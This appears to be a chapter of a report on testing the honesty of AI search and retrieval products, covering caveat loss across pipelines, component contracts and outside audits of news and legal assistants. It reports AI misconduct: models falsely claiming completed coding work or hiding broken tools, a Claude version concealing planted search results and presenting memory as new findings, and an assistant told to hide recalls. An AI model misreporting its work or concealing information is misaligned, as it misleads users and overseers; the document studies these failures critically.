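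The shares also depend on how the tester divides the system. Suppose the tester counts the query, the index and the retriever as three components, and the passages improve only when all three are perfect. The tester must then split the 7 shared points four ways, so the generator's share falls from 13.5 to 11.75 points, although neither the system nor its errors have changed. Finer divisions also require more tests, because five components have 32 possible combinations of original and replacement parts.

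If the same language model writes the query and the answer, some of the 21.5 points attributed to the retriever in this example may be errors by that model, because perfect passages replace everything that happens before reading, including the query. A tester could measure this by having a person write the queries while keeping the original index, retriever and generator. Without this test, a developer might buy a better search tool when the problem is the model's queries.

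### When blame has no single answer

A single wrong answer can be just as hard to trace to one component. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, a user asks which stock exchange lists a company called Retail Emporium. The documents don't contain the answer, but the reranker passes on irrelevant chunks that mention New York, and the generator answers the New York Stock Exchange. Leung and colleagues blame the reranker, but one could equally blame the generator for not declining to answer, because fixing either component might have prevented the error.

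Rules for choosing between causes can also conflict. In Doctor-RAG, the main description assigns a failure to the earliest error, but the detailed procedure assigns it to the retriever whenever at least one good query failed. Suppose a system first sends a bad query, then a good one that finds nothing. The first rule assigns the failure to the query, while the second assigns it to the retriever.

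A developer can settle such cases by choosing the cheapest repair that works. This is a reasonable way to improve a product, but it doesn't establish who is legally responsible for the error.

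## Whether honest components make an honest system

A product won't necessarily be honest just because its search tool, model and filters each did well when tested separately. Developers often want to conclude that it will be, but good results for the parts only narrow down what can go wrong.

### The argument for composition

Call a step faithful if its output claims nothing that its input doesn't support and keeps every qualification that matters. Suppose a search tool passes on a page faithfully, a summariser shortens it faithfully, and a generator writes a faithful answer from the summary. If y ≤ x means that text y is faithful to text x, then

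answer ≤ summary and summary ≤ page, so answer ≤ page.

The same reasoning is valid for any number of steps, but it proves only that the answer is faithful to the page, which may be false. It doesn't cover what the system tells the user about its own work, such as how many sources it checked.

Faithfulness also has to be exact. Most tests accept a summary that means nearly the same as the original, and small differences add up when summaries are themselves summarized. "The minister has reportedly resigned" can become "The minister is said to have resigned", then "According to reports, the minister has resigned", and finally "The minister has resigned". A lenient judge might accept each change, but the last sentence is not a faithful summary of the first, because it states a report as fact.

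### How sound parts can mislead a user

A planted page is the simplest counterexample. Someone publishes a false claim that a medicine is safe in pregnancy, the search tool finds the page, and the generator reports the claim accurately with a link. Both parts have done what their tests require. The answer is false but still honest by the definitions above, like the answer with Shannon's wrong birth year. However, the person who planted the page has used the system to deceive the user.

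A summarising step that drops "reportedly" is worse, because it makes an accurate text misleading. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested this with a version of the telephone game, in which players whisper a message from one to the next. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash an invented news story about library renovations and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They repeated this step 100 times, in 100 separate runs. Of the 26 details they tracked, an average of 8.8 survived. The name of the city always survived, but half of the hedges disappeared after a single step. The facts those hedges qualified often remained, so a budget that was "likely to increase" could become one that would increase.

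The story contained only two hedges, and the instruction to share the important parts can encourage a model to drop them. Relaying also toned down overconfident texts. In a second study, ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very hesitant to absolutely certain, all moved towards the same moderate confidence. That is still a problem if the original confidence matched the evidence, especially since people in the study rated the relayed texts as more credible.

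*Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a similar loss in a system where one agent interviews a writer, another extracts the information, and a third answers readers' questions. The extracted notes didn't adequately separate stated facts from inferences and uncertain claims, so the answers presented them all with equal confidence.

Instructions given to an honest model in a product can also make it mislead. For example, a shop's AI assistant might be told never to mention product recalls. When a customer asks what to know before buying a heater that has been recalled, the assistant lists only the heater's good points. Without the instruction, the same model would mention the recall, and the instruction itself contains no claims.

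Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal account of such cases. Let cl(A) be everything that a set of capabilities A makes possible, including A itself. If u and w together produce f, but neither does so alone, then

cl({u}) = {u} and cl({w}) = {w}, but cl({u, w}) = {u, w, f}.

In the shop example, u is the model's ability to follow instructions, w is the instruction to conceal recalls, and f is the misleading answer. Spera concludes that checking components one by one gives no formal guarantee for the whole. Spera works for an AI company and has a provisional patent on the methods in the paper, but the result doesn't depend on either. Spera also concedes that the underlying mathematics is old. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points out that software engineers have long studied the same problem in programs whose features work separately but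 conflict when combined.

The theorem shows that harmful combinations can exist, not that they are common. Spera found that 42.6% of recorded tasks involving several tools had a step with two or more prerequisites. Most such steps are presumably harmless, such as booking a flight, which requires both a price and a visa check first.

A filter can make an honest answer misleading even without an instruction to conceal anything. For example, a product that cuts every answer to two sentences may remove a generator's closing statement, "I couldn't confirm this date." The user may then read an unconfirmed date as a fact, although the generator's full answer was honest and the filter added nothing false.

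### Three steps at 95%

Real components are not perfectly faithful, so testers need to know how their error rates combine. Suppose a tester runs a summariser, a generator and a filter separately on the same 1,000 caveats, and each loses 50. The number that would survive all three steps depends on how much those losses overlap.

| Overlap between losses | Caveats lost | Caveats kept |
|---|---|---|
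| None: each step loses a different 50 | 150 | 85% |
| As much as chance would produce (independence) | About 143 | 85.7% |
| Complete: every step loses the same 50 | 50 | 95% |

The middle figure is 0.95³. For any three steps with success rates p₁, p₂ and p₃, the share P that survives all of them satisfies

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2) ≤ P ≤ min(p₁, p₂, p₃).

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the lower bound for safety checks on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by calling tools. The bound is useful for three reliable steps but soon becomes useless as the chain gets longer. If each of 20 steps is 95% reliable, the reliability of the whole chain could be anywhere from 0% to 95%, and would be 36% if the steps were independent. To guarantee that 95% of caveats survive three steps without assuming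 independence, each step would need to keep about 98.3% of them.

Steps that run on the same model will probably lose many of the same caveats, which moves the result towards 95%. Bensalem and colleagues point out that the lower bound still holds in that case but is too low, so a good system might fail to qualify.

A more serious difficulty is that the 95% may not hold once the parts are connected. The tester measured the generator on the original caveats, but in the product it receives the summariser's versions. The exact formula is the chain rule:

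P = p₁ × p₂|₁ × p₃|₁₂.

Here p₂|₁ is the share of caveats kept by the first step that the second also keeps, and p₃|₁₂ is the share of caveats kept by both earlier steps that the third also keeps. This formula doesn't assume independence, but the tester has to run the assembled system to measure its terms. If the summariser turns "reportedly" into a vague "it seems", and the generator keeps only 60% of the caveats that reach it, the result is 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.95, or 54%, far below the supposed minimum of 85%.

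The form of a caveat can make a large difference to whether it survives when a model compresses text. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote each of 60 invented claims in two ways, with the caveat either in a bracketed aside or in a labelled field for the claim's certainty. A model then compressed the claim along with other notes to fit a tight word limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 30.3% of the labelled caveats and 14.4% of the asides, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the asides longer didn't help them survive.

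Kwon set limits as low as 12 words for eight notes, so the low survival rates are weak evidence about ordinary summaries. The gap of about 15 points between asides and labels is more informative, because everything else was the same. Some of the losses were fairly harmless because the whole claim disappeared along with its caveat. A claim that survives without its caveat is misleading. At a limit of 25 words, Haiku stored 28% of claims with asides as plain facts, but only 11% of those with labels.

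### Certifying a part for stated inputs

Engineers handle this dependence on inputs with assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract pairs an assumption about what a part receives with a guarantee about what it then does. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that guarantees to issue refunds only within the authorised limit, assuming that a policy service gives it valid authorisation information. If the service supplies the wrong limit, the agent can overpay without breaking its contract.

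A search assistant might have contracts like these:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool | The query asks for what the user wants to know | Returns relevant pages, with their sources and dates |
| Summariser | The pages state how certain each claim is | Attaches a matching certainty label to each claim |
| Generator | The labels are correct, and no instruction requires concealment | States no claim more confidently than its label allows |
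| Filter | The answer marks its caveats | Removes no marked caveat |

The contracts fit together only if the earlier parts, or something outside the system, ensure that each assumption holds. Writing the contracts down exposes the gaps. No part guarantees that a page is true, so a planted page can pass through the system without breaking any contract. The generator's contract assumes there are no instructions to conceal information, but nothing in the table prevents a company from adding one. The filter's contract assumes that caveats are marked, but the generator's contract doesn't require it to mark them.

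A high score on a contract can also mislead. *ScenicProver* (2025) defines a run of the system as satisfying a contract if the assumption A implies the guarantee G, which is logically true whenever A is false. Suppose the generator receives labels in 600 of 1,000 runs and respects them in 570. The 400 runs without labels satisfy the contract automatically, so the score is 97%, although the generator receives and respects labels in only 57% of runs. A report should therefore state how often the assumption held (60%) and how often the guarantee held when it did (95%).

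Contracts also differ in how strongly the software enforces them. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes three levels: a prompt may only tell the model what to do, a program may check the output and reject or repair a violation, or the model may be unable to break the rule. A developer could tell the summariser to keep certainty labels, reject any summary without them, or have other software copy the labels so that the summariser can't change them. Labels are much easier to check for than caveats in ordinary prose, which can take many forms. Kwon reports that automatic checks for hedges and attributions catch only about half of the losses. Checking that a label is present doesn't establish that it is correct.

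*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that no algorithm can predict in general whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, prediction is possible in principle but still intractable. The paper also shows that agents individually proven safe can behave unsafely as a group. These results rule out a verification method that works for every agent, but a tester can still measure how often a particular system keeps caveats on a stated set of inputs.

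### When a checker makes the whole better than its parts

A system can also be more truthful than its parts. Suppose a generator writes 100 claims, 20 of them false. A checker compares them with sources and deletes 18 of the false claims, but also four of the 80 true ones. The user sees 78 claims, two of which are false. That error rate of 2.6% is lower than both the generator's 20% and the 6% of claims on which the checker decided wrongly.

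This works only if the checker catches the mistakes that the generator makes. If both run on the same model, the checker may accept a false claim for the same reason that the generator wrote it. A checker that deleted only six of the 20 false claims would leave an error rate of 15.6% (14 of 90). Shared weaknesses therefore do harm when one step is supposed to catch another's errors, although they help when every step must keep a caveat, because the steps then fail on the same few cases.

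Where a check runs also matters. In a pilot with ten notes, Kwon used a check that looked for lost caveats and told the model to restore them. The check repaired eight notes and increased input text by 23.4%, but none of the final results changed. The model had usually restored the caveat as an aside, and the next compression step removed it again. The pilot is very small, but it shows why a developer should check the final answer or make sure later steps can't undo the repair.

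### Can a system be dishonest if none of its parts is?

When a summariser drops a caveat, the user gets a false impression even though no component has asserted anything it took to be false. Whether the system is dishonest depends partly on what counts as the speaker.

Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if it is the speaker's best guess from what it has observed. A page might describe a rumour that a football coach will resign and give good evidence that the rumour is false. If the summariser passes on only "the coach will resign" and the generator repeats it, the answer is honest when the speaker is taken to be the generator, because it is the generator's best guess from the summary, but dishonest when the speaker is taken to be the whole system, which has also observed the page.

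One can reasonably object that this treats a stored page as a belief. The answer isn't a lie in Ren and colleagues' sense, because no part of the system holds a contrary belief. The system is more like a person who remembers a story but forgets that it turned out to be false. Calling every such loss dishonest would also make it harder to tell a careless product from one that conceals things.

The opposing argument compares AI systems to organisations. If an engineer records a defect, an editor cuts it from the summary, and a salesperson sincerely assures customers that the product is sound, customers could fairly complain that the company misled them, because it had the information and controlled who received it. People who use an AI product are in a similar position, since they deal with the whole product and not with the generator alone. If only the beliefs of the parts mattered, a developer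 could also avoid a charge of dishonesty by removing unwelcome search results before the generator sees them.

That last point is persuasive, but in that case the person who designed the filter does hold the contrary belief. Where nobody intended the loss, "misleading" seems more accurate than "dishonest". Testers don't have to settle this to apply the wider standard of honesty, which forbids false impressions of what the system knows or did. They only need to compare the answer with the system's records. They can also ask the product whether a claim was confirmed. If it replies that the claim was only a rumour, the information was still available, and the original answer is harder to excuse.

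### Broken search tools and misreported code

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards released with the model, describes two tests that compare models' accounts of their work with what they did. One is the broken-search test, which resembles the disabled-tool test in the GPT-5 card. The search tool is unavailable, and the model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed ten times as often as Astra.

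The other test looks for misleading statements at the end of coding tasks, such as false reports that the model has completed an action, checked its work or left something running in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra, again at maximum effort. OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to elicit dishonesty, so it doesn't expect the rates to match those in ordinary use. The ratios alone don't show how common the problem is, since 50% against 5% and 1% against 0.1% are both tenfold differences.

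Both tests also ran without the developer prompt that all of OpenAI's own products carry, which is meant to prevent this kind of deception. The results are good evidence that the bare Astra model needs less help to give an honest account, at least on tasks like these, but they don't show that ChatGPT became ten times more candid about failed searches. They may be more relevant to outside companies that build on the models without a similar prompt.

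Another result in the same card shows how much an instruction can change such a comparison. OpenAI tested models on workplace tasks, such as handling email and sales records, with and without a policy that told them when to ask for the user's approval. The table shows how often the models caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak.

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
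|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. This test measures careful action, not honesty, so the developer prompt might not have the same effect on the broken-search test. But the result shows that the ratio between two models can change considerably once the rest of the product is in place.

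OpenAI later ran slightly updated versions of the tests for two smaller models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the new broken-search test nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol and misreported coding work nearly eight times as often. These ratios are larger than the earlier ones, but they come from different versions of the tests, so they don't show that GPT-6 Sol is more honest than Astra.

### The search results that Claude left out

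Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a case where the model didn't report search results it had received. This happened during an automated audit of an unfinished version of the model, in which a second AI system played the user and wrote the tool results. The user asked what Claude would most like to look up, and Claude searched for recent research on how language models work internally. The auditing system returned fake news stories about Anthropic disbanding its team in this field amid a scandal.

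Claude's system prompt stated that the user wouldn't see the raw results. Claude replied with a cheerful summary of progress in the field, which it drew from its existing knowledge but presented as the findings of a look at recent developments. It didn't mention the stories or any doubt about them.

Anthropic thinks the most likely cause was training against prompt injection, the practice of hiding malicious instructions in text that a model will read. That training taught the model to ignore suspicious tool output. Claude may instead have been protecting its developer, and repeating the test with fake stories about another company would help distinguish the two explanations.

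Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with a tool that breaks it down into about three million features, which researchers interpret by looking at the texts that activate each one. Features related to prompt injection, and one that the researchers labelled "holding back one's true thoughts", were active when the model processed the fake stories and before it answered. Anthropic concludes that the model correctly identified the stories as planted, but also represented its silence as a form of concealment. Researchers can mislabel features, so this is only suggestive evidence of what the model believed.

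If the interpretation is right, the system misled its user while at least one part of it held a contrary belief. Yet each part was defensible on its own. Hiding raw results keeps an interface tidy, and ignoring planted text protects users from the false page in the earlier counterexample. Together they left the user with a false account of the search. Claude could have kept the protection and avoided the deception by saying that the results looked fabricated and that it was answering from memory.

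Anthropic found the same pattern in other training records, including one where the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capital letters. It considers silence about a suspected injection desirable in many cases, but finds it undesirable that the model seems to treat this silence as hiding something from the user.

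## Testing finished products from the outside

Anthropic had the tool output and could see the model's internal activity, so it could find out why Claude left out its search results. A newspaper, law firm or regulator usually sees only the product's answer and perhaps some links. Several groups have still tested news assistants, search engines and legal research tools with only that information.

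### Setting up the test

The tester needs questions with known answers and should finalize them before seeing how any product responds. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to keep the ones that produce embarrassing answers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) guarded against this in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research tools, by publicly registering their questions before the test.

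The same product can behave differently for a paying customer, in another country or language, or late in a long conversation. The tester therefore chooses and records the account type, place, language and settings, and asks each question in a new conversation. For each answer, the tester saves the full text, the date, and every link with the sentence it is attached to. Graders need the date because they have to judge the answer by the facts of that day.

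One answer per question is weak evidence. Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) describes asking ChatGPT twice for the source of a Washington Post quotation. ChatGPT first named the New York Times, then gave the right article with a working link.

Experts then grade the answers against a written standard, ideally without knowing which product generated them. A second expert should independently grade a sample of the answers to show how much the grades depend on the grader.

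Outside testers need an account, which the vendor can refuse. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests from Magesh and colleagues for access to its Westlaw research tool, and granted access only after they had released their first results.

### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a test run by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The organisers chose the questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", without considering difficulty. They hid the assistants' names from the 271 journalists who graded the 2,709 answers.

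The journalists looked for problems with accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact. They could rate each problem as minor or significant, and an inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and at least one problem, minor or significant, in 81%.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy |
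|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

The last column, calculated from the published counts, leaves out misquotations. With those included, each of the four assistants had accuracy problems in 18–22% of answers. Gemini came last overall because of its sourcing, even though it made the fewest serious factual errors. Sourcing problems include answers without any source and claims that the cited page doesn't support. The overall share of answers with accuracy problems was 20%, so reading the 45% as the share of false answers more than doubles it.

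Bad sourcing still matters because it prevents readers from checking an answer, although few of them try. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, only 4% of people in a 2026 survey of 27 markets often or always click through from a chatbot to the original source.

The test differed from ordinary use in some ways. Each question began with a request such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", which may have led assistants to attach a broadcaster's name to claims from elsewhere. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites also lifted the blocks during the test, so the assistants had more good material than usual.

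The graders weren't neutral either, since broadcasters compete with these products for readers and want regulators to act. Project teams reviewed every significant issue the journalists reported. This should have removed unfounded complaints, but it wouldn't have found errors the journalists missed. The methodology gives no figure for how often two journalists agreed.

The BBC ran a similar test on its own in December 2024 and found a significant issue in 51% of answers. In the BBC's part of the new study, the figure was 37%. This suggests some improvement, but its size is uncertain. The earlier test used paid versions of three of the four assistants, which may have given them an advantage. The questions for the later test had to be set further in advance, so they probably covered fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants.

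EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In Poland, the readership research body Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa has since replicated the study. Its results were presented in January 2026, and Markowska (2026) describes them in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* as close to those from other countries.

### NewsGuard's monitor of false claims

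NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asks chatbots about false claims already spreading online. A chatbot can repeat the claim, refute it or decline to respond. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The table adds the two preceding months, when the audit covered 11 chatbots. For the August audits, the last column is the remainder.

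| Audit | Repeated the claim | Declined | Refuted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard attributes the rise to a trade-off in which chatbots stopped declining questions once they could search the web, but repeated falsehoods more often. The table shows that they also refuted more of them. NewsGuard (2025) announced in a press release that the average fail rate had doubled. But NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) defines the fail rate as false claims plus non-responses, and by that definition it fell from 49% to 35%. Only the rate of false claims doubled. That rate may well be the more important figure, because a false answer misinforms users rather than just leaving them uninformed, as a refusal does.

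Greater willingness to answer probably explains only part of the rise from 18% to 35%. In August 2024, chatbots answered 69% of the questions and repeated the false claim in 26% of those answers (18 ÷ 69). If they had answered every question with the same error rate, the total would have been 26%, which accounts for about half of the rise. The rest could come from unreliable search results, or from harder questions, including those that chatbots used to decline. NewsGuard didn't test the same chatbots with search on and off, so its figures can't separate these explanations.

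The choice of month also matters, since comparing August 2024 with July 2025 would have shown a rise of only two points. Figures for individual chatbots are even less stable. In June 2025, NewsGuard (2025) collected 30 answers from each of 11 chatbots, so one answer moves a chatbot's rate by 3.3 points. AdNews' *AI false information rate nearly doubles* (2025) gives rates for August ranging from 10% for Claude to 56.67% for Inflection's Pi, which correspond to 3 and 17 answers out of 30. Chance could explain a gap of two or three answers but is unlikely to explain one this large.

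### Chatbots, search summaries and ordinary search

A chatbot's false answer is easier to judge when the tester knows what an ordinary search would have shown. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with search engines. The US public broadcaster and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026, they put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines, and also collected the AI-written summaries that three of the engines place above their results.

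An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed this standard on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it, and mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph.

On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. To compare them with ordinary search, NPR counted only complete failures, meaning answers that didn't challenge the story at all and results pages whose only relevant links repeated it. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often. One sound link was enough for a search engine to pass, so the chatbots' better result is fairly impressive.

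Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked most of the stories. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than 15 and usually failed to debunk the stories, but the sample is very small.

NPR also describes a study from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in AI Overviews. Most of the unsupported claims had no citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated. Google replied that an Overview sometimes combines several pages. That may explain why some true claims have no citation, but readers still can't check them.

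### Finding the article behind a quotation

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a more direct test of citations by the Tow Center. Researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and copied an excerpt from each article, using only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results. In February 2025, they gave the excerpts to eight AI search tools and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

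The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, never declined to answer, and expressed doubt only 15 times. Only Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free versions, but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

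Grok 3's 94% error rate includes some cases in which it named the right article but gave a link that led to an error page. In all, 154 of its 200 citations led to error pages. The researchers ran each query only once, so the differences between similar tools may not be reliable.

### Legal tools sold as free of hallucination

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research assistant, Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters claimed it avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content in Westlaw. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested these claims with 202 questions. Some were about points of law, disagreements between courts or simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and others contained false premises.

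Legal experts graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly cited a source as support, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave a correct answer without citing support. Another grader, who hadn't seen the original verdicts, graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the verdicts 85.4% of the time.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
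|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | About 46% |

The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows that Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate only because it so often gave no complete answer. It searches a smaller collection of articles about legal practice, which explains many of these cases. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to contain an error.

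LexisNexis's claim can be true of the citations even when the answer is false. In one example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, by linking to a real case that another judge had decided. When LexisNexis released a new version of the tool, the company explained that it promised "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucination. A lawyer could easily have taken the original slogan as a promise about the answers.

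Magesh and colleagues conclude that the legal tools hallucinate less than GPT-4 without search. This is probably right, but the comparison isn't a proper paired test. They told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have increased its errors, and the legal tools have their own instructions, which outsiders can't see. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, but the study can't show how much of the difference comes from its legal database.

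### Working back from the answer to the cause

These tests show what answers users get, at least on the chosen questions and dates, but they rarely show which part of a product failed. In May 2025, weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that he was still pope. As with chatbots' denials of Nicolás Maduro's capture, the answer alone doesn't reveal the cause. Copilot also said Francis was still pope but gave the date of his death in the same answer, so it evidently had the newer information and failed to use it.

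Citations can narrow the possibilities further. The EBU traced a claim that a bird flu vaccine trial was "underway" to a BBC article from 2006, so the system had relied on an outdated page. In another case, Gemini listed fentanyl-related items among the goods subject to US tariffs, although the White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Here the page was sound, but the generator misread it. However, a product's links may not include everything the model received, and some answers have no links.

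Outsiders can also look for patterns in a product's errors. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software adds citations after writing the text and withholds any case that Westlaw marks as bad law. If so, a sensible filter was removing the citation that would have exposed the error. Only Thomson Reuters could confirm this.

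Showing that the weights are at fault is harder still. The EBU couldn't identify the models behind Copilot and Perplexity because the free versions didn't let users choose a model or show which one was the default. Even if testers knew the model, they would have to run the same weights outside the product.

### Are the questions fair?

Developers often object to the choice of questions. OpenAI called the Tow Center's first experiment, in 2024, "an atypical test of our product" and complained that the researchers had withheld their data and methodology. Columbia Journalism Review replied that the researchers had described the method to OpenAI but hadn't shared the data before publication. The data is now public. Google similarly called NPR's questions "rare" and said that many of the answers counted as failures offered useful context and links.

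The objection has some force, because few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from. The Tow Center's 60% is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI search misleads its users. Its researchers acknowledge that the task may not be typical. They chose it because ordinary search engines do it easily, and they expected a tool that couldn't find the article to report that. Even a rare question can show that a product will invent a source.

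Unusual questions don't always make a product look worse. In the legal study, the tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, so removing these would have lowered their scores. The EBU used popular questions and still found serious problems, though its results varied greatly by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. A different set of equally ordinary questions could therefore have changed the overall figure considerably.

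Developers can best settle the dispute because they have records of what people ask. They could test their products on a representative sample of those questions and let outsiders check the grading. The EBU wants them to publish results regularly by language and country.

Some companies have instead changed how their products respond to the queries in published failures. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. This helps anyone who asks those exact questions, but repeating the test with the same 30 questions would show an improvement even if the products handled other false stories no better.

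## Repeating a test when the index and the model change

A repeated test can mislead even if no company has patched its product for the questions it failed. Suppose a tester finds errors in 5% of a product's answers in March and in 8% in October. The product may have become worse, the search tool may have returned different pages, the judge may have become stricter, or the rise may be chance.

### What can move between two runs

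| What can move | How it changes | Can an outside tester hold it still? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The company puts a new version behind the same name | Only where it sells dated versions |
| System prompt | The company edits it | Not in a finished product |
| Router | It starts skipping searches or choosing another model | Not in a finished product |
| Search index | It gains and loses pages | Only by supplying a collection |
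| Ranking | The same pages appear in a different order | Only by supplying a retriever |
| Pages | Publishers edit, move, delete or block them | By saving copies |
| User's location | The search tool tailors results to a place | Yes |
| Sampling | The model picks among likely words partly at random | No, but repeated runs average it out |
| Judge | Its model changes, or its own searches return other pages | Partly, with a dated judge and saved pages |

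A model's name may not identify its weights, even on a single day. According to a footnote in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for that model, ordinary ChatGPT conversations use a slightly different version of GPT-5.6 Sol from the one in the API and the coding product Codex.

The right answer can change too. *VistaHop* (2026), a test of visual web research, puts a date in any question whose answer may change. For example, "Who runs the company?" becomes "Who ran the company on 1 March 2026?" The reference answer then stays the same, although the search results may still change.

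*LongSearchEval* (2026), which tests long web searches, distinguishes three ways of repeating a test. The first is to recalculate the scores from its 1,600 saved records, which uses the same data each time. The second is to run the judge again on those records, which may give different marks because the judge's provider may have changed the model. The third is to open the cited pages again, which may fail. A fourth way is to run the tested system again, which can be affected by any change in the table.

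### ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known study of a model changing over time, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), is now mainly of historical interest. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and initially reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got much worse.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon pointed out that every number in the test was prime. A model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would show this collapse without losing any mathematical ability. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou later used equal numbers of primes and non-primes, accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, so the change was real but much smaller than the first figures had suggested.

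In another of their tests, the share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. In both tests, a change in the model's habits looked like a loss of skill. Anyone repeating a test of honesty could misread the results in the same way, for example if a new version states its doubts in words that the judge doesn't recognise.

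### How much the search side can matter

Changing only the retriever can move a score as much as changing the model. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 the same questions and documents with two retrievers. It got 55.9% right with BM25, an old method that matches words, and 70.1% with a newer one that compares meanings. A search company is unlikely to change its ranking this much overnight, but smaller changes could still shift scores by more than the differences testers want to detect.

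Live search adds further variation. *VistaHop* attributes it to time, location and provider, and argues that these make the evidence harder to find but don't invalidate the questions. That argument is reasonable for a test with dated questions, but the scores still aren't comparable, because a model tested in a week when the search tool worked poorly would look worse.

### When the answers leak onto the web

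A search tool can also find the test itself. Researchers call this search-time contamination. If someone posts the answers online between two runs of the test, the system can look better on the second run for that reason alone.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search products on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. Each product found a copy of the exam on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data, while answering about 3.4% of the questions. In one case, the product rejected its own answer in favour of the one in the copy.

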